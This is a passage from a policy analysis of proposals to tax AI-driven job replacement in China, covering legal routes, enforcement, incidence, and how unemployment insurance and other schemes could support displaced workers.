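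In *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025) used the cut as a natural experiment. They first compared robot installations in Korean industries with installations in the same industries in Japan, which uses robots almost as widely and made no such change. After 2018, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year relative to Japanese ones. Using data from 2014 to 2021, they then compared Korean firms that lost part of the credit with similar firms that kept all of it. Investment at the affected firms fell by about 3% of total assets. A fuller version of the paper appears in *Essays on the real effects of Taxation* (2026).

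A 30% fall is surprisingly large for a two-point change in price. The new government was also raising other taxes on large companies and cutting their research credits, and firms may have expected more such changes. The estimate from the comparison with Japan would include the effects of all this, as well as of any slump specific to Korean electronics. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since a second method gave a result that just missed statistical significance.

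The summary of the 2025 paper reports that affected firms increased employment, but the full results are weaker. Across all affected firms, employment rose by 2%, which could be due to chance. Among larger and older firms, which can raise money easily, it rose by about 4%, but their total wage bill hardly changed, so the extra staff were probably low-paid. Sales and profits at these firms also improved, which suggests that the old credit had encouraged them to buy robots they didn't need. Firms that had trouble raising money cut investment by 5% or more of their assets and did not add staff. Kang, Lee and Quach (2024) similarly found that employment rose by 3.8% and earnings per worker fell at firms with yearly revenue of 50 to 200 billion won.

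Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, found that Japanese firms eligible for a tax credit on productive equipment adopted more robots.

| Change in the rules | Equipment | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| China, VAT credit for equipment, 2004–2009 | Investment up 38.4% | Fell in the pilot region |
| China, faster depreciation, from 2014 | Over 80% of eligible investment unclaimed | Probably little change |
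| China, VAT refunds, 2018 | No significant change in the mix of capital and labour | Rose |
| United States, bonus depreciation | Up 10–17% for each 20 points of bonus | Rose |
| South Korea, smaller automation credit, 2018 | Robot installations down about 30% relative to Japan | No clear change overall; up about 4% at firms with easy access to finance |

Almost all of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and much of it comes from factories. A call centre that gets cheaper AI will answer roughly the same number of calls, so the American result may be a poor guide to office work.

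### Three ways to rebalance

The most direct remedy is to lower employers' contributions. In the example, employer and employee together pay 35.5% of wages, so each percentage point brings in up to about 250 billion yuan a year nationwide. Cutting the employer's rate by five points would cost up to 1.24 trillion yuan. China has made cuts of that size before. Liu Zuo cites tax and fee reductions of more than 1 trillion yuan in every year since 2017, including more than 2.6 trillion in 2020. But to recover the money from profits, the government would have to raise the corporate income tax from 25% to about 33%, even if profits didn't fall in response.

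That money lowers the cost of employing the clerk by 4,000 yuan, from 100,000 to 96,000. This saves her job if the AI costs 97,000 yuan but not if it costs 80,000. Even abolishing the employer's contributions would only bring her cost down to 80,000. Most of the money would also go to employers who had no plans to replace anyone. If the five-point cut saved one job in every 50, each job saved would cost the state 200,000 yuan a year, twice what the worker costs her employer. The effect on hiring may also fade, because employers competing for staff tend to pass on lower contributions as higher pay.

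A narrower, cheaper cut would exempt employers from contributions for new graduates in their first year. If all 12 million or so graduates found jobs at the clerk's salary, this would cost about 240 billion yuan. It would target the group for whom the evidence of lost job openings is strongest.

Lower contributions avoid the two main problems with a charge on each job replaced, because they don't require proof that AI caused a job loss and don't give new firms an advantage over old ones.

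A hiring credit concentrates the money on employers that add staff. At 10,000 yuan per job, it would cost 120 billion yuan a year if China met its recent annual target of 12 million new urban jobs. Much of that would still pay for hiring that would have happened anyway, and a shrinking firm would get nothing for keeping 50 more people than it otherwise would have. Firms might also dismiss staff one year and claim the credit for replacing them the next. South Korea used to deal with this by taking credits back when headcount fell. KPMG's *2025 Tax Reform* reports that South Korea has dropped that rule and extended its credit to the end of 2028, and that it now pays more to employers that keep people longer. The new version is close to what Jiang asked for in October.

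Making the tax rules for equipment less generous would raise revenue. If firms had to depreciate ten-year machinery over its life instead of writing it off at once, the state would collect 225 billion yuan more in the first year for every trillion yuan of machinery. Most of that is tax it would otherwise have collected later, and the lasting gain is about 47 billion yuan. Ending the extra 5% VAT credit would raise 6.5 billion yuan for every trillion yuan of purchases by advanced manufacturers. South Korea's results suggest that the loss in output might be small where the old rules had encouraged wasteful investment.

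But these changes would affect factories, while Jiang is worried about office jobs. The call-centre firm owns no equipment to write off. If a third of its 3 million yuan AI bill pays for its supplier's servers, losing the write-off would add about 16,000 yuan a year to the bill, far less than the 7 million yuan the firm gains by cutting 100 posts. A change in contributions would affect office jobs far more than any change to the equipment rules. For factory jobs, the government can easily change those rules, because the instant write-off and the extra VAT credit both expire at the end of 2027 unless it renews them.

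## Creating the charge in Chinese law and collecting it

Jiang suggested either a new tax or a compensation fee. A tax would take longer to create but would be easier to enforce. A fee could start sooner and reserve the money for displaced workers, but it would go against a long campaign to cut the fees that Chinese companies pay.

### Passing a tax

Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), only a statute can introduce a tax or set its rate. The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, meets in full once a year, so its Standing Committee, which usually meets every two months, passes most tax laws. When the Standing Committee adopted the VAT Law in December 2024, 14 of China's 18 taxes had their own statute, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2024). The other four rested on older State Council regulations, but the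 State Council can't create a new tax by regulation without the legislature's permission.

The finance ministry and the tax administration would normally write the bill, and the State Council would submit it. The Legislation Law then normally requires three readings in the Standing Committee, at least 30 days for public comment, and approval by more than half of all members. Two readings are enough if members broadly agree. If major disagreement over whether the law is needed stalls the bill for two years, the committee's leaders can drop it.

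The NPC Standing Committee meets every two months, so three readings take at least four months. The Tariff Law took six months, from October 2023 to its adoption in April 2024, covered in NPC Observer's legislative newsletter *April 2024* (2024). The VAT Law took about five years. The government consulted the public in November 2019, and the Standing Committee began its readings in December 2022 and finished two years later. Both laws mostly restated taxes that China already collected. An AI tax would need new definitions, and ministries would disagree about it, so three to five years from the decision to draft it seems a reasonable guess. That is slow for a tax meant to steer technology, because such a tax has to come early to work.

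The legislature could save time by first authorising the State Council to tax AI by regulation, normally for no more than five years. This would suit a trial in a few provinces, but authorisation doesn't guarantee that a tax will follow. The Standing Committee authorised a five-year property tax pilot in October 2021, but Lou Jiwei, a former finance minister, said in a July 2024 speech that China still had no such tax after more than 20 years of proposals, mainly because of conflicting interests (translated in Wang 2024, *Lou Jiwei on Key Challenges in China's Next Fiscal and Tax System*).

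### Creating a fee instead

A compensation fee would have to fit one of China's existing categories of non-tax charge. One category is the administrative fee, which the finance ministry's 2004 rules define as a payment for a specific service, set to cover its cost. A firm that replaces its clerks with software receives no service from the state, so a compensation fee fits this category badly.

A "government fund" fits better. Despite its name, it is a levy, which the finance ministry's 2010 rules describe as money the state collects for a particular public purpose without giving the payer anything in return. A law, an administrative regulation or a document from the Party leadership and the State Council must provide for it. Since 2014 the State Council has normally required a law or an administrative regulation for levies on companies, but it can issue the regulation itself, without a vote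 in the legislature.

If the regulation leaves the details open, a ministry applies to the finance ministry, stating who would pay, how much, for what purpose and when the charge would end. The finance ministry consults the payers and normally has 90 working days, a little over four months, to decide. If the levy is a percentage of sales or a surcharge on a price, as a charge on AI spending might be, the State Council makes the final decision. One to two years seems realistic for the whole process, including writing the regulation. The end date in the application is also useful because the tax is temporary in most of the models that support taxing automation.

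The obstacle is the government's campaign against fees. The Ministry of Finance (2014) banned officials from collecting any administrative fee missing from a published list. *2023年以来涉交通运输业国家主要财税金融*, a digest of policies for transport firms, includes later instructions to open complaint channels and publicly expose illegal charges. Liu Zuo, a former tax official, wants to turn social insurance contributions and other fees that resemble taxes into taxes. In the article that Zhao and Jia translated, he points out that taxes supplied only 52.4% of government revenue in 2024. A new levy on employers would be legal if the State Council approved it, but the government has spent years trying to remove such charges.

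### Which budget the money enters

China has four government budgets. Xinhua's *Report on central, local budgets* (2010) records that the State Council began sending the legislature separate budgets for government funds and state capital that year, and was still testing one for social insurance.

| Budget | Main income | Revenue in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Taxes and many fees | 21.97 trillion yuan |
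| Government funds | Levies for particular purposes, and land sales | 1.43 trillion yuan, without land sales |
| State capital | Profits that state-owned companies hand over | 0.68 trillion yuan |
| Social insurance | Contributions and subsidies | 12.01 trillion yuan |

Money from an AI tax would go into the general public budget and mix with other revenue. If the charge went into a government fund instead, officials could spend the money only on the fund's stated purpose. They also couldn't spend more than the fund held, so a fund for displaced workers could run short if layoffs rose faster than payments into it.

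The difference is smaller in practice because the government can dedicate a tax to one purpose. Lou noted that China uses its consumption tax on vehicles and fuel specifically for roads. The general budget also transfers about 2.5 trillion yuan a year to the social insurance budget, so revenue from an AI tax could reach unemployed workers through an existing channel.

### A levy on employers who miss a quota

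China already charges employers for not employing certain people. The Disabled Persons' Employment Security Fund collects money from those that employ too few disabled workers. The fund's 2015 rules set the quota at no less than 1.5% of staff and let each province choose its own figure. The yearly charge is:

charge = (staff × quota − disabled employees) × average yearly wage at the firm

A firm with 500 staff and a 1.5% quota should employ 7.5 disabled people, and the rules don't round the number. If it employs none and its average wage is 80,000 yuan, it would owe 600,000 yuan under the formula. A 2023 finance ministry notice reduces the charge until the end of 2027. Firms pay 90% of it if disabled people make up less than 1% of their staff and 50% if they make up at least 1%. Firms with 30 staff or fewer pay nothing.

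| Disabled employees | Shortfall | Charge by formula | Charge after discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 600,000 yuan | 540,000 yuan |
| 4 | 3.5 | 280,000 yuan | 252,000 yuan |
| 5 | 2.5 | 200,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| 8 | None | 0 | 0 |

Hiring the first disabled worker saves the firm 72,000 yuan, but employing her costs 100,000, including social insurance contributions. Hiring the fifth saves 152,000. A firm far below its quota may therefore decide to pay the charge instead of hiring. In their 2019 reform plan, the planning agency and five other bodies conceded that the fund was not having its full effect. The charge also gives firms a slight incentive to replace workers. If the firm with no disabled employees cuts 100 posts, its quota falls from 7.5 people to six and it saves 108,000 yuan a year.

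Officials can run this charge because they can count certified disabled employees and the rules state how many a firm should have. No rule states how many clerks a call centre should have, and both past headcount and staffing norms have the faults described earlier. An alternative is to require a firm to spend a minimum share of its value added, meaning its sales minus its purchases from other firms, on staff:

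charge = rate × (required share × value added − staff costs)

Suppose the call-centre firm has sales of 60 million yuan and buys 5 million yuan of goods and services, so its value added is 55 million. Its 500 staff cost 50 million, or 91% of value added. After it buys 3 million yuan of AI and cuts 100 posts, its value added is 52 million and its staff cost 40 million, or 77%. If the required share is 80%, the firm should spend 41.6 million on staff, so it falls short by 1.6 million. At a rate of 50% on the shortfall, it owes 800,000 yuan a year.

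A new firm that started with 400 staff and the same AI would owe just as much, while one that bought the AI and kept all 500 staff would owe nothing. The tax office wouldn't have to define AI. But a firm whose profits rose because its product became popular would also pay. Officials would also have to set a required share for every industry, because a factory full of expensive machines would need a much lower one than a call centre. The charge would in effect be a tax on profits and depreciation above a threshold, which again raises the question of how to balance taxes on capital and labour.

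China may also not want to copy the local control in the disability employment fund. Shenzhen Disabled Persons' Federation's *关于2023年深圳市残疾人就业保障金征收有关事项的通告* (2023) applies a quota of 0.5% and calculates the charge from 60% of the city's average wage. If cities had the same freedom over an AI charge, they could lower it to attract companies that planned to replace staff.

### How the pollution fee became a tax

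In 1982 China introduced national rules for charging factories a pollution fee, and at the start of 2018 it replaced the fee with an environmental protection tax. BRITACOM, a forum of tax administrations linked to China's Belt and Road programme, lists the tax among the country's 18 taxes. When Lou, then finance minister, presented the bill in August 2016, he said that enforcement of the fee was weak and that local governments and departments interfered with it. The local environment bureau both assessed and collected the fee, and it answered to a local government that might want to spare a large employer.

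A factory now works out its own tax and files a return with the tax office, which compares it with monitoring data from the environment bureau. If a return looks wrong, the tax office can ask the bureau to check it, and the bureau has 15 days to reply. The law sets a minimum of 1.2 yuan per unit of air pollution and lets provinces charge up to 12 yuan. A factory that emits 95 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which counts as 100,000 units, owes between 120,000 and 1.2 million yuan before any discount. Local governments keep the money in their general budgets and no longer have to spend it on the environment.

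The government published a draft in June 2015, so the conversion took two and a half years even though officials already had a base, rates and a list of payers. An AI charge would start with none of these. It would also face at least as much local pressure, because many cities want AI companies and firms that use AI. This pressure favours a tax over a fee, with labour bureaus checking job losses as environment bureaus check emissions. But labour bureaus have no equivalent of a chimney monitor for establishing why a job disappeared.

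### Telling AI from a fall in orders

To collect a charge per job, the tax office would need each firm to declare its headcount, its volume of work, its AI purchases and the reason for closing each post. It could check some of this itself, because it collects both VAT and social insurance contributions. An inspector could then allow for changes in the volume of work:

posts lost to higher productivity = old staff × (new workload ÷ old workload) − new staff

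Suppose the call-centre firm answered 10 million calls a year with 500 staff and now has 400. If it still answers 10 million calls, the formula gives 100. If calls have fallen to 9 million, it gives 50. If they have fallen to 8 million, it gives zero, because lost orders explain the whole staff cut.

AI may have eliminated those 50 posts, but better training or a simpler phone menu could have had the same effect. An invoice for AI dated shortly before the cut is good evidence but not proof. The law could therefore presume that AI was the cause unless the firm shows otherwise. The disabled workers' fund similarly treats an employer that fails to report on time as having no disabled employees. A presumption would still charge some firms wrongly, but fewer than a tax on every AI user whose headcount falls, because the formula excludes job cuts due to lost orders.

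The formula works for calls because they are easy to count. A marketing department has no comparable unit of output, so the inspector might use sales instead. But if AI lets the call-centre firm cut its prices by 10%, its sales fall by 10% even though it handles the same number of calls. The formula then gives 50 posts when the true figure is 100.

AI can cause a fall in orders. If a bank installs a chatbot that handles 2 million calls, its call-centre contractor has less work and cuts 100 jobs. The contractor bought no AI and the bank had no call staff of its own to replace, so neither would owe anything under a charge per job, even though AI replaced 100 people.

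### Ways to avoid the charge

A charge per job would need a rule for staff whom a firm transfers to an agency before cutting their jobs. Under the disabled workers' fund, agency workers at first counted as the agency's staff. Since 2020, a finance ministry notice has let the agency and its client agree which of them counts a disabled worker placed with the client. If an AI charge allowed the same choice, the client could assign its most replaceable jobs to whichever company owed less, so the law would have to count people where they work. The fund's definition of staff also generally requires a contract of at least a year, which would exclude many flexible workers.

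Exempting small firms, as the fund does, would create another gap. A company with 500 staff could split into 17 companies with no more than 30 staff each, unless the tax office counted companies with the same owner together.

Relabelling is harder to stop. An insurer could rename 100 clerks "AI trainers", keep them for a year and then close the posts because the training project had ended. A tax on AI spending has the same problem when AI is bundled into general software. The tax office could classify software by what it does, but so much ordinary software now contains some AI that a broad definition would cover nearly every office. A narrow definition would be easy to design around.

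Chinese businesses that buy AI directly from abroad could withhold the tax themselves, as they already have to do with VAT on services from foreign suppliers. But the call-centre firm could set up an affiliate in Singapore that buys the AI, answers the calls and bills the Chinese company for "customer service". The tax office would then see an invoice for an imported service that doesn't mention AI.

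A tax would give inspectors more power to pursue these cases than a government fund would, because the tax collection law covers only taxes. A fund's own rules would have to give inspectors their powers. When an employer fails to pay the disabled workers' fund, for example, the collector has to pass the case to the finance department, which issues a warning and sets a deadline. An employer that misses the deadline owes a surcharge of 0.5% a day, ten times the rate for late taxes.

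### Who would bear the cost

The company that sends the money to the tax office may not bear the cost. Economists call the way the burden is finally shared the tax's incidence, and it depends largely on who can most easily go elsewhere. A 10% tax on the call-centre firm's 3 million yuan of AI services would come to 300,000 yuan a year. If every rival buys the same AI, they can all raise their prices, and the firm can cover the tax with a 0.5% increase on its sales of 60 million yuan. The banks and insurers then pay, and may pass the cost on to their own customers. If foreign rivals pay no such tax, the firm can't raise its prices and has to accept lower profits or pay its staff less. If its 400 staff bore the whole tax, each would lose 750 yuan a year.

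A charge for each job replaced by AI would affect wages when workers are hired. Suppose an employer offering a clerk 80,000 yuan a year expects an even chance of replacing her with AI after five years, and the charge is 20,000 yuan. The expected cost is 10,000 yuan, or 2,000 a year over the five years. The employer may therefore offer her 78,000, and she would pay for the charge even if AI never replaced her.

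This is more likely if Jiang is right that displaced office workers can't find similar work in other industries, because those still in office jobs then can't easily refuse lower pay. But a charge that makes AI more expensive also gives employers more reason to keep people, which supports wages. This effect is strongest when the charge is high enough to prevent replacements. With a low charge meant only to raise money, firms replace nearly as many people as before, so workers get little protection in return for any fall in pay.

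A tax on unusually high profits, like the one Li Wenlong proposed, is harder to pass on to customers because it gives an AI supplier no reason to raise its prices, just as it would not change firms' decisions to automate. The supplier's shareholders therefore bear most of the cost.

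## Spending the money on displaced workers

If the charge is meant as compensation, the money has to reach the people who lose work to AI. China already runs three schemes that could deliver it: unemployment insurance, the minimum living allowance (a payment to poor households) and subsidised training. They give some help to a person who loses a steady job after years of contributions, but much less to a graduate who never finds one or a laid-off translator who starts delivering meals.

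### What a laid-off clerk can claim

The clerk in the earlier examples earns 80,000 yuan a year, and she and her employer together pay about 1% of that into unemployment insurance. If software replaces her, she can draw benefits as long as she has contributed for at least a year, did not resign and registers as unemployed. The Social Insurance Law lets her claim for up to 12 months with less than five years of contributions, 18 months with five to ten years, and 24 months with more than ten.

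The benefit is normally between the local minimum living allowance and the minimum wage, as Zhou Xinda (2026) explains in *失业保险基金当期结余连续赤字 如何完善保障？*. A well-paid clerk therefore loses a larger share of her income than a badly paid one. The insurance fund also pays recipients' health insurance contributions.

According to Caixin's *2025年失业保险发放1616亿元保生活待遇 同比增长超30%* (2026), the fund spent 161.6 billion yuan on this support in 2025, and 5.57 million people were drawing benefits at the end of the year. Dividing the spending by that number gives 29,000 yuan each. But the number of recipients grew by a fifth during the year, and dividing by the average of the opening and closing numbers gives about 32,000. The examples below use 30,000 yuan a year, or 2,500 a month. This is 42% of the clerk's old annual take-home pay of 71,252 yuan, and she receives less than that in cash because the 30,000 yuan includes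 her health contributions.

Most unemployed people get nothing from the fund. In *弄清中国的就业数据* (2026), the commentator Qin Shuo uses the official unemployment rate to estimate that about 26 million people in Chinese cities are out of work. If so, only about 21% of them draw benefits. The share is about 17% worldwide and 56% in high-income countries. One reason is that the scheme insured 249 million people at the end of 2025, while Chinese towns and cities had 475 million workers.

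Someone without insurance can apply for the minimum living allowance, which tops up a household's income to a local standard. The National Bureau of Statistics' *2025年社会民生统计报告* (2026) gives the average standard as 832 yuan a month per person in cities and 621.2 in the countryside. About 5.96 million people received the urban allowance and 33.4 million the rural one. If the clerk has a child and a husband who earns 5,000 yuan a month, the family's income is 1,667 yuan per person, twice the average urban standard, so it gets nothing. If she lives alone with no income or savings, she gets about 14% of her former take-home pay.

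The insurance fund also subsidises people who earn a vocational certificate. Qiu Yue's *失业保险打出稳就业“组合拳”* (2026) describes a notice that, until the end of 2026, opens this subsidy to people drawing unemployment benefit. The certificate has to suit the employer's industry, be in a digital or green occupation, or appear on a local list of skills in short supply. A worker can normally claim once a year and doesn't have to be hired to qualify.

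### Flexible workers and graduates

China's labour ministry counts more than 200 million flexible workers. Nobody knows the precise number, partly because an office worker who drives for a ride-hailing platform in the evening may count as one. In *关于灵活就业，我们讨论太多知道太少* (2026), Tian Jin of the Economic Observer explains that many have no legal employment relationship, which gives a worker most of her rights. Many also don't want to join the employees' pension and health schemes, because the contributions are high and they worry about claiming benefits in a different city from the one where they paid. They prefer the cheaper schemes for residents.

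虎嗅网's *如何让2亿灵活就业者上社保？* (2026) reports that only 16.5% of flexible workers pay into all five kinds of social insurance. Only 20.2% of delivery riders and 10.5% of ride-hailing drivers have an employee pension. Work-injury cover is spreading faster, with 37.27 million people enrolled, but it pays nothing when there is no work.

Unemployment insurance is therefore poorly suited to the most likely kind of displacement. If most displaced office workers soon find worse-paid jobs, they are unemployed for only a few weeks but lose income for years. The economist Zhu Tian points out in Qin Shuo's article that a laid-off employee who starts driving or making deliveries doesn't appear among benefit recipients. A payment that replaced part of their lost pay would help these workers more. If the clerk's new job pays 60,000 yuan instead of 80,000, covering half the gap would cost 10,000 yuan a year, a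 third of the cost of keeping her on unemployment benefit.

Most new graduates have never contributed, so they have no claim either. China expected 12.7 million of them in 2026, according to Xinhua's *稳就业促增收，2026年将这样发力* (2026). The state mostly helps them look for work. Guo Jun's *1至9月全国城镇新增就业1052万人* (2026) lists recruitment drives, job services on campus and individual follow-up for those who leave university without work. Employers can also get up to 1,500 yuan for hiring a recent graduate or a registered unemployed person aged 16 to 24, if they sign a contract and pay at least three months of contributions. That is 1.5% of what the clerk costs her employer in a year, too little to change many hiring decisions.

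### An insurance fund with little to spare

The unemployment fund took in 207.5 billion yuan in 2025 and spent 216.5 billion. Caixin's *China's Unemployment Insurance Fund Posts Deficit as Benefit Payments Jump* (2026) attributes the gap to higher payments and reduced contribution rates. The fund still had 325.3 billion yuan in reserve, enough for 18 months of spending. It ran a surplus of 3.7 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026.

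The reserve is less useful than its size suggests, because each province holds its own. 金融界's *每收入100元就要花掉97.4元，失业保险基金紧平衡成常态，谁最受影响？* (2026) reports that some places have less than a year of spending in reserve and so may not pay the fund's training subsidies. A city where many call centres have closed because of AI could run short while another province's reserve goes unused. Tang Jue, an economist at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, suggests moving part of the surpluses to provinces in deficit.

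The government could also restore the old contribution rates. The cut saved employers 187.4 billion yuan in 2025, nearly as much as the fund collected in contributions. But higher contributions make workers more expensive relative to software, so restoring the old rates would add to the displacement the money is meant to address.

Some of the fund's money could do more good. In 2025 the fund refunded 33.6 billion yuan to employers that laid off few or no staff, more than eight times what it spent on certificates. Tang's team found that the refunds did very little to prevent layoffs at listed companies. A refund is small compared with what a firm can gain by cutting jobs. The invented call-centre firm and its 500 staff pay about 400,000 yuan a year in unemployment contributions, so even the highest refund, 60%, would be worth only 240,000 yuan, while cutting 100 posts gains the firm 7 million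 yuan a year. Tang would scale the refunds back or end them, and spend the money on the unemployed.

### Better unemployment benefits

Unemployment insurance is the quickest scheme to expand because its offices, records and payment systems already exist. In *中国失业保险制度变迁与就业促进功能扩展*, Fan Shiming describes how China's scheme took on more tasks during the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, though mostly as emergency measures. A similar expansion for workers displaced by AI could probably start within months.

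It is less clear that benefits should last longer. Fan Wei (2010), in *我国失业保险法律制度的问题及其完善*, criticised the scheme for covering too few people, setting benefits badly and paying them for too long. Two years is already generous for someone who has contributed for a decade, and more time out of work may make her less attractive to employers. Higher payments and easier entry would help more people, but not the translator who is already delivering meals.

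### Cover for flexible workers

A flexible worker who joins the employee pension scheme pays the whole contribution, which is 20% of the income used to calculate it. The article on 虎嗅网 proposes that the worker pay 8% and the government add 10%. For a worker contributing on an income of 50,000 yuan a year, the payment would fall from 10,000 yuan to 4,000. The article estimates the net cost to the state at 119 billion yuan a year for 100 million people and 238 billion for 200 million.

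Those figures look low. They come to 1,190 yuan a person, but a 10% subsidy on an income of 50,000 yuan costs 5,000 yuan, which is a gross cost of 500 billion yuan for 100 million people. The estimate must either subtract large savings elsewhere or assume that most people would contribute on a very small income.

The subsidy would reach workers in the kinds of jobs that many displaced people end up in, but they would benefit only in old age. Insuring them against unemployment is harder. A delivery rider who logs off for a month might have lost her work, fallen ill or gone home for the harvest, and no employer can confirm which. If joining is voluntary, the people who expect to claim will be the most likely to join.

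Reform of unemployment insurance has also been slow. Yukari Sawada wrote in *Growing Role of the Unemployment Insurance under COVID-19 in China* that the scheme was starting to widen its membership during the pandemic, but she thought it was too early to call this a change of direction. Health insurance reform is further along. Qin Shuo reports that in September 2026 seven government bodies set out to bring more flexible workers into the employee scheme over about three years, partly by dropping household registration rules in the biggest cities.

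### Training accounts

Some Chinese economists propose "skills accounts", which Farquharson says would pool money from the state, employers and employees. Workers could presumably choose their own courses. If each of the three paid in 0.5% of the clerk's salary, her account would grow by 1,200 yuan a year and reach 6,000 after five years. That might pay for a short course but not for training in a new profession. A graduate would start with an empty account, and a rider has no employer to pay a share. Unless the state makes a large first deposit, the accounts would help people displaced in the 2030s far more than those displaced now.

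Cai Fang wants the government to pay most of the cost of training. His June 2026 article, which Pekingnology translates in *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, calls for longer courses and no arbitrary limit on how often a worker can retrain, because new skills go out of date ever faster. Xu Peiyu's *今年以来就业形势总体稳定* (2026) reports the labour ministry's target of 10 million subsidised training places a year until 2030.

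Training may prepare people for jobs that are bad or don't exist. Farquharson finds that official policy promotes jobs as AI trainers and as data annotators, who label examples for AI systems to learn from. People who discuss these jobs online describe low pay, repetitive tasks, little chance of promotion and certificates that employers don't value. The government also gives grants for making AI video, despite the glut of short dramas.

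In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* (2024), Cai observed that the more skilled jobs technology creates usually go to different people from those who lost the old ones, and may go to a different generation. A 50-year-old bookkeeper who passes a course in data analysis still has to compete with a 23-year-old who studied it for four years. The state could pay colleges partly according to how many trainees are in suitable work a year later, but colleges would then have a reason to reject applicants who are harder to place, such as the bookkeeper.

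### Cai Fang's programme

Cai's article appeared on 19 June in Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's top training school, two days after Jiang spoke at the Caixin summit. Beyond relief for people who lose their jobs, Cai wants to bring minimum wages closer to a living wage, turn the basic pension for residents into one that every older person gets without contributing, and raise the minimum living allowance and extend it to more people. The last idea draws on universal basic income.

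Cai's reason is that AI makes it harder to decide who deserves help. To pay only the right people, officials have to know who lost work through no fault of their own and which skills would have kept them safe. Cai thinks both questions are becoming impossible to answer, so the state should lower its thresholds and cover more people. Officials would then also not have to prove that AI caused a particular job loss.

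Each part would help a different group. A higher wage floor benefits low-paid employees who keep their jobs, but others could lose theirs. If it raises the annual cost of a packer from 50,000 yuan to 60,000, and a machine does the work for 55,000, the employer has a reason to buy the machine. The wage floor also does little for riders paid per delivery. A pension that doesn't require contributions would protect people whose records have gaps after years of casual work, though a woman displaced at 45 would wait a long time for it.

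The minimum living allowance could change fastest, because local governments already adjust it. Raising it by 100 yuan a month for all 39.4 million recipients would cost about 47 billion yuan a year. A true universal basic income of 832 yuan a month for all 1.4 billion people in China would cost 14 trillion yuan a year, or 10% of the 140.2 trillion yuan of GDP that 国家统计局's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026) records. That cost probably explains why Cai borrows from the idea instead of adopting it.

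The article names no tax to pay for any of this. In 2024, however, Cai wrote that replacing workers with AI has strong externalities, meaning costs that fall on people other than the employer. A charge like Jiang's depends on that premise. He also called for a "Chinese-style welfare state", built at a speed to match Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips double in capacity about every two years. In 2026 he instead asked for change at "a measured, gradual pace". He may have changed his mind, or he may have been more cautious because he was writing for the Party's newspaper.

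### A budget for one million workers

Suppose AI displaces one million workers in a year. At current benefits, each would cost the state 30,000 yuan for a full year. A more generous version might cost 60,000 yuan per worker, with 48,000 paid in cash (60% of the clerk's old salary) and 12,000 spent on health contributions and training. The cash would come to 4,000 yuan a month, well above the minimum wage, so the government would have to drop its usual ceiling on benefits.

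| Who claims, and for how long | Cost at 30,000 yuan a year | Cost at 60,000 yuan a year |
|---|---|---|
| All one million, for 12 months | 30 billion yuan | 60 billion yuan |
| All one million, for 6 months | 15 billion yuan | 30 billion yuan |
| One in five, for 12 months | 6 billion yuan | 12 billion yuan |

The last row is closest to how the system works now. It is cheap because most people get nothing.

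A one-off charge of 20,000 yuan for each job replaced would raise 20 billion yuan if every employer paid. That would cover six months of benefits for everyone at the current rate, with 5 billion yuan left over, but only a third of a full year at the higher rate. A 10% tax on AI services would raise less from the firms that replace workers. The call-centre firm spends 30,000 yuan a year on AI for each post it cuts, so a million such posts would yield 3 billion yuan a year. Raising 30 billion yuan would require taxing 300 billion yuan of AI spending, most of it by firms that had replaced nobody.

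China doesn't need a new tax to cover 30 billion yuan, which is 0.02% of GDP. Ending the refunds, as Tang proposes, would cover it. Supporting seven million displaced workers, a tenth of the number of jobs Citi estimates are at risk, would cost 210 billion yuan a year at current benefits. That is slightly more than the unemployment fund's income in 2025, and it would require new money.

### When the revenue stops

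A charge on replacing workers raises money only while firms are replacing them. Suppose firms replace a million workers a year for three years and then stop. Suppose also that each worker needs two years of support at 30,000 yuan a year. The amounts below are in billions of yuan.

| Year | Workers replaced | Revenue at 20,000 yuan a job | Revenue at 60,000 yuan a job | Cost of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
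| 1 | 1 million | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 million | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 million | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | None | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 3 million | 60 | 180 | 180 |

The lower charge pays for a third of the support. The higher one pays for all of it, but only if the government saves the first year's surplus of 30 billion yuan until the fourth year. The government could do that more easily with a fund reserved for displaced workers than through the general budget, where other ministries would want the money. The higher charge would also deter employers from replacing some workers, which would reduce both the revenue and the need for it.

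Saving works when support has an end date, but not when workers' losses last. A clerk who earns 20,000 yuan a year less for 20 years loses 400,000 yuan, far more than any modest charge would raise from her employer. Saving also doesn't help anyone displaced before the charge exists, and a tax could take three to five years to pass. A tax on AI spending suits long-term needs better, because firms keep paying it for as long as they use the software. But it raises little at first, so the state would have to borrow or draw on other revenue.

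### The argument over cash

Xi Jinping has long resisted giving cash directly to households. Bloomberg's *Xi's AI Nightmare Is an Out-of-Control Welfare State* (2026) traces this to a fear that handouts would set a precedent and later backfire on the Party. China largely avoided them during the pandemic, and in December 2021 Xi told economic officials that some other countries had "embraced populism" and pampered many of their people. Once a government starts paying a benefit, people come to expect it, and China's ageing population already strains its budget.

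The worry about dependence applies to some extent to unconditional payments, but little to unemployment insurance. People pay into the insurance in advance, can collect benefits for at most two years, and cannot claim them if they resign. The benefits are also below the minimum wage, so few people would give up a clerk's salary to live on them.

Many Chinese economists think the greater danger is spending too little. In Farquharson's survey, they fear that weaker demand would lead firms with falling sales to replace still more workers to save money, which would weaken demand further. Tang argues that paying unemployment benefit to more people, and at a higher rate, would raise consumption a lot, because people without work tend to spend what they receive. But Farquharson finds that most proposals for financing better social security rely on VAT, which consumers largely pay. Benefits funded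 by VAT would still raise demand if they moved money to people who spend more of it, but by less than benefits funded by a tax on profits that companies would otherwise have saved.

The argument about demand supports a large programme more than a narrow one. An extra 30 billion yuan for a million displaced workers is too small to revive consumption in an economy of 140 trillion yuan. Universal pensions or cover for 200 million flexible workers might be large enough, but these are the slowest reforms. One economist in Farquharson's survey warns that reform could take ten to twenty years, and fears that falling prices and weak demand could become entrenched before then.

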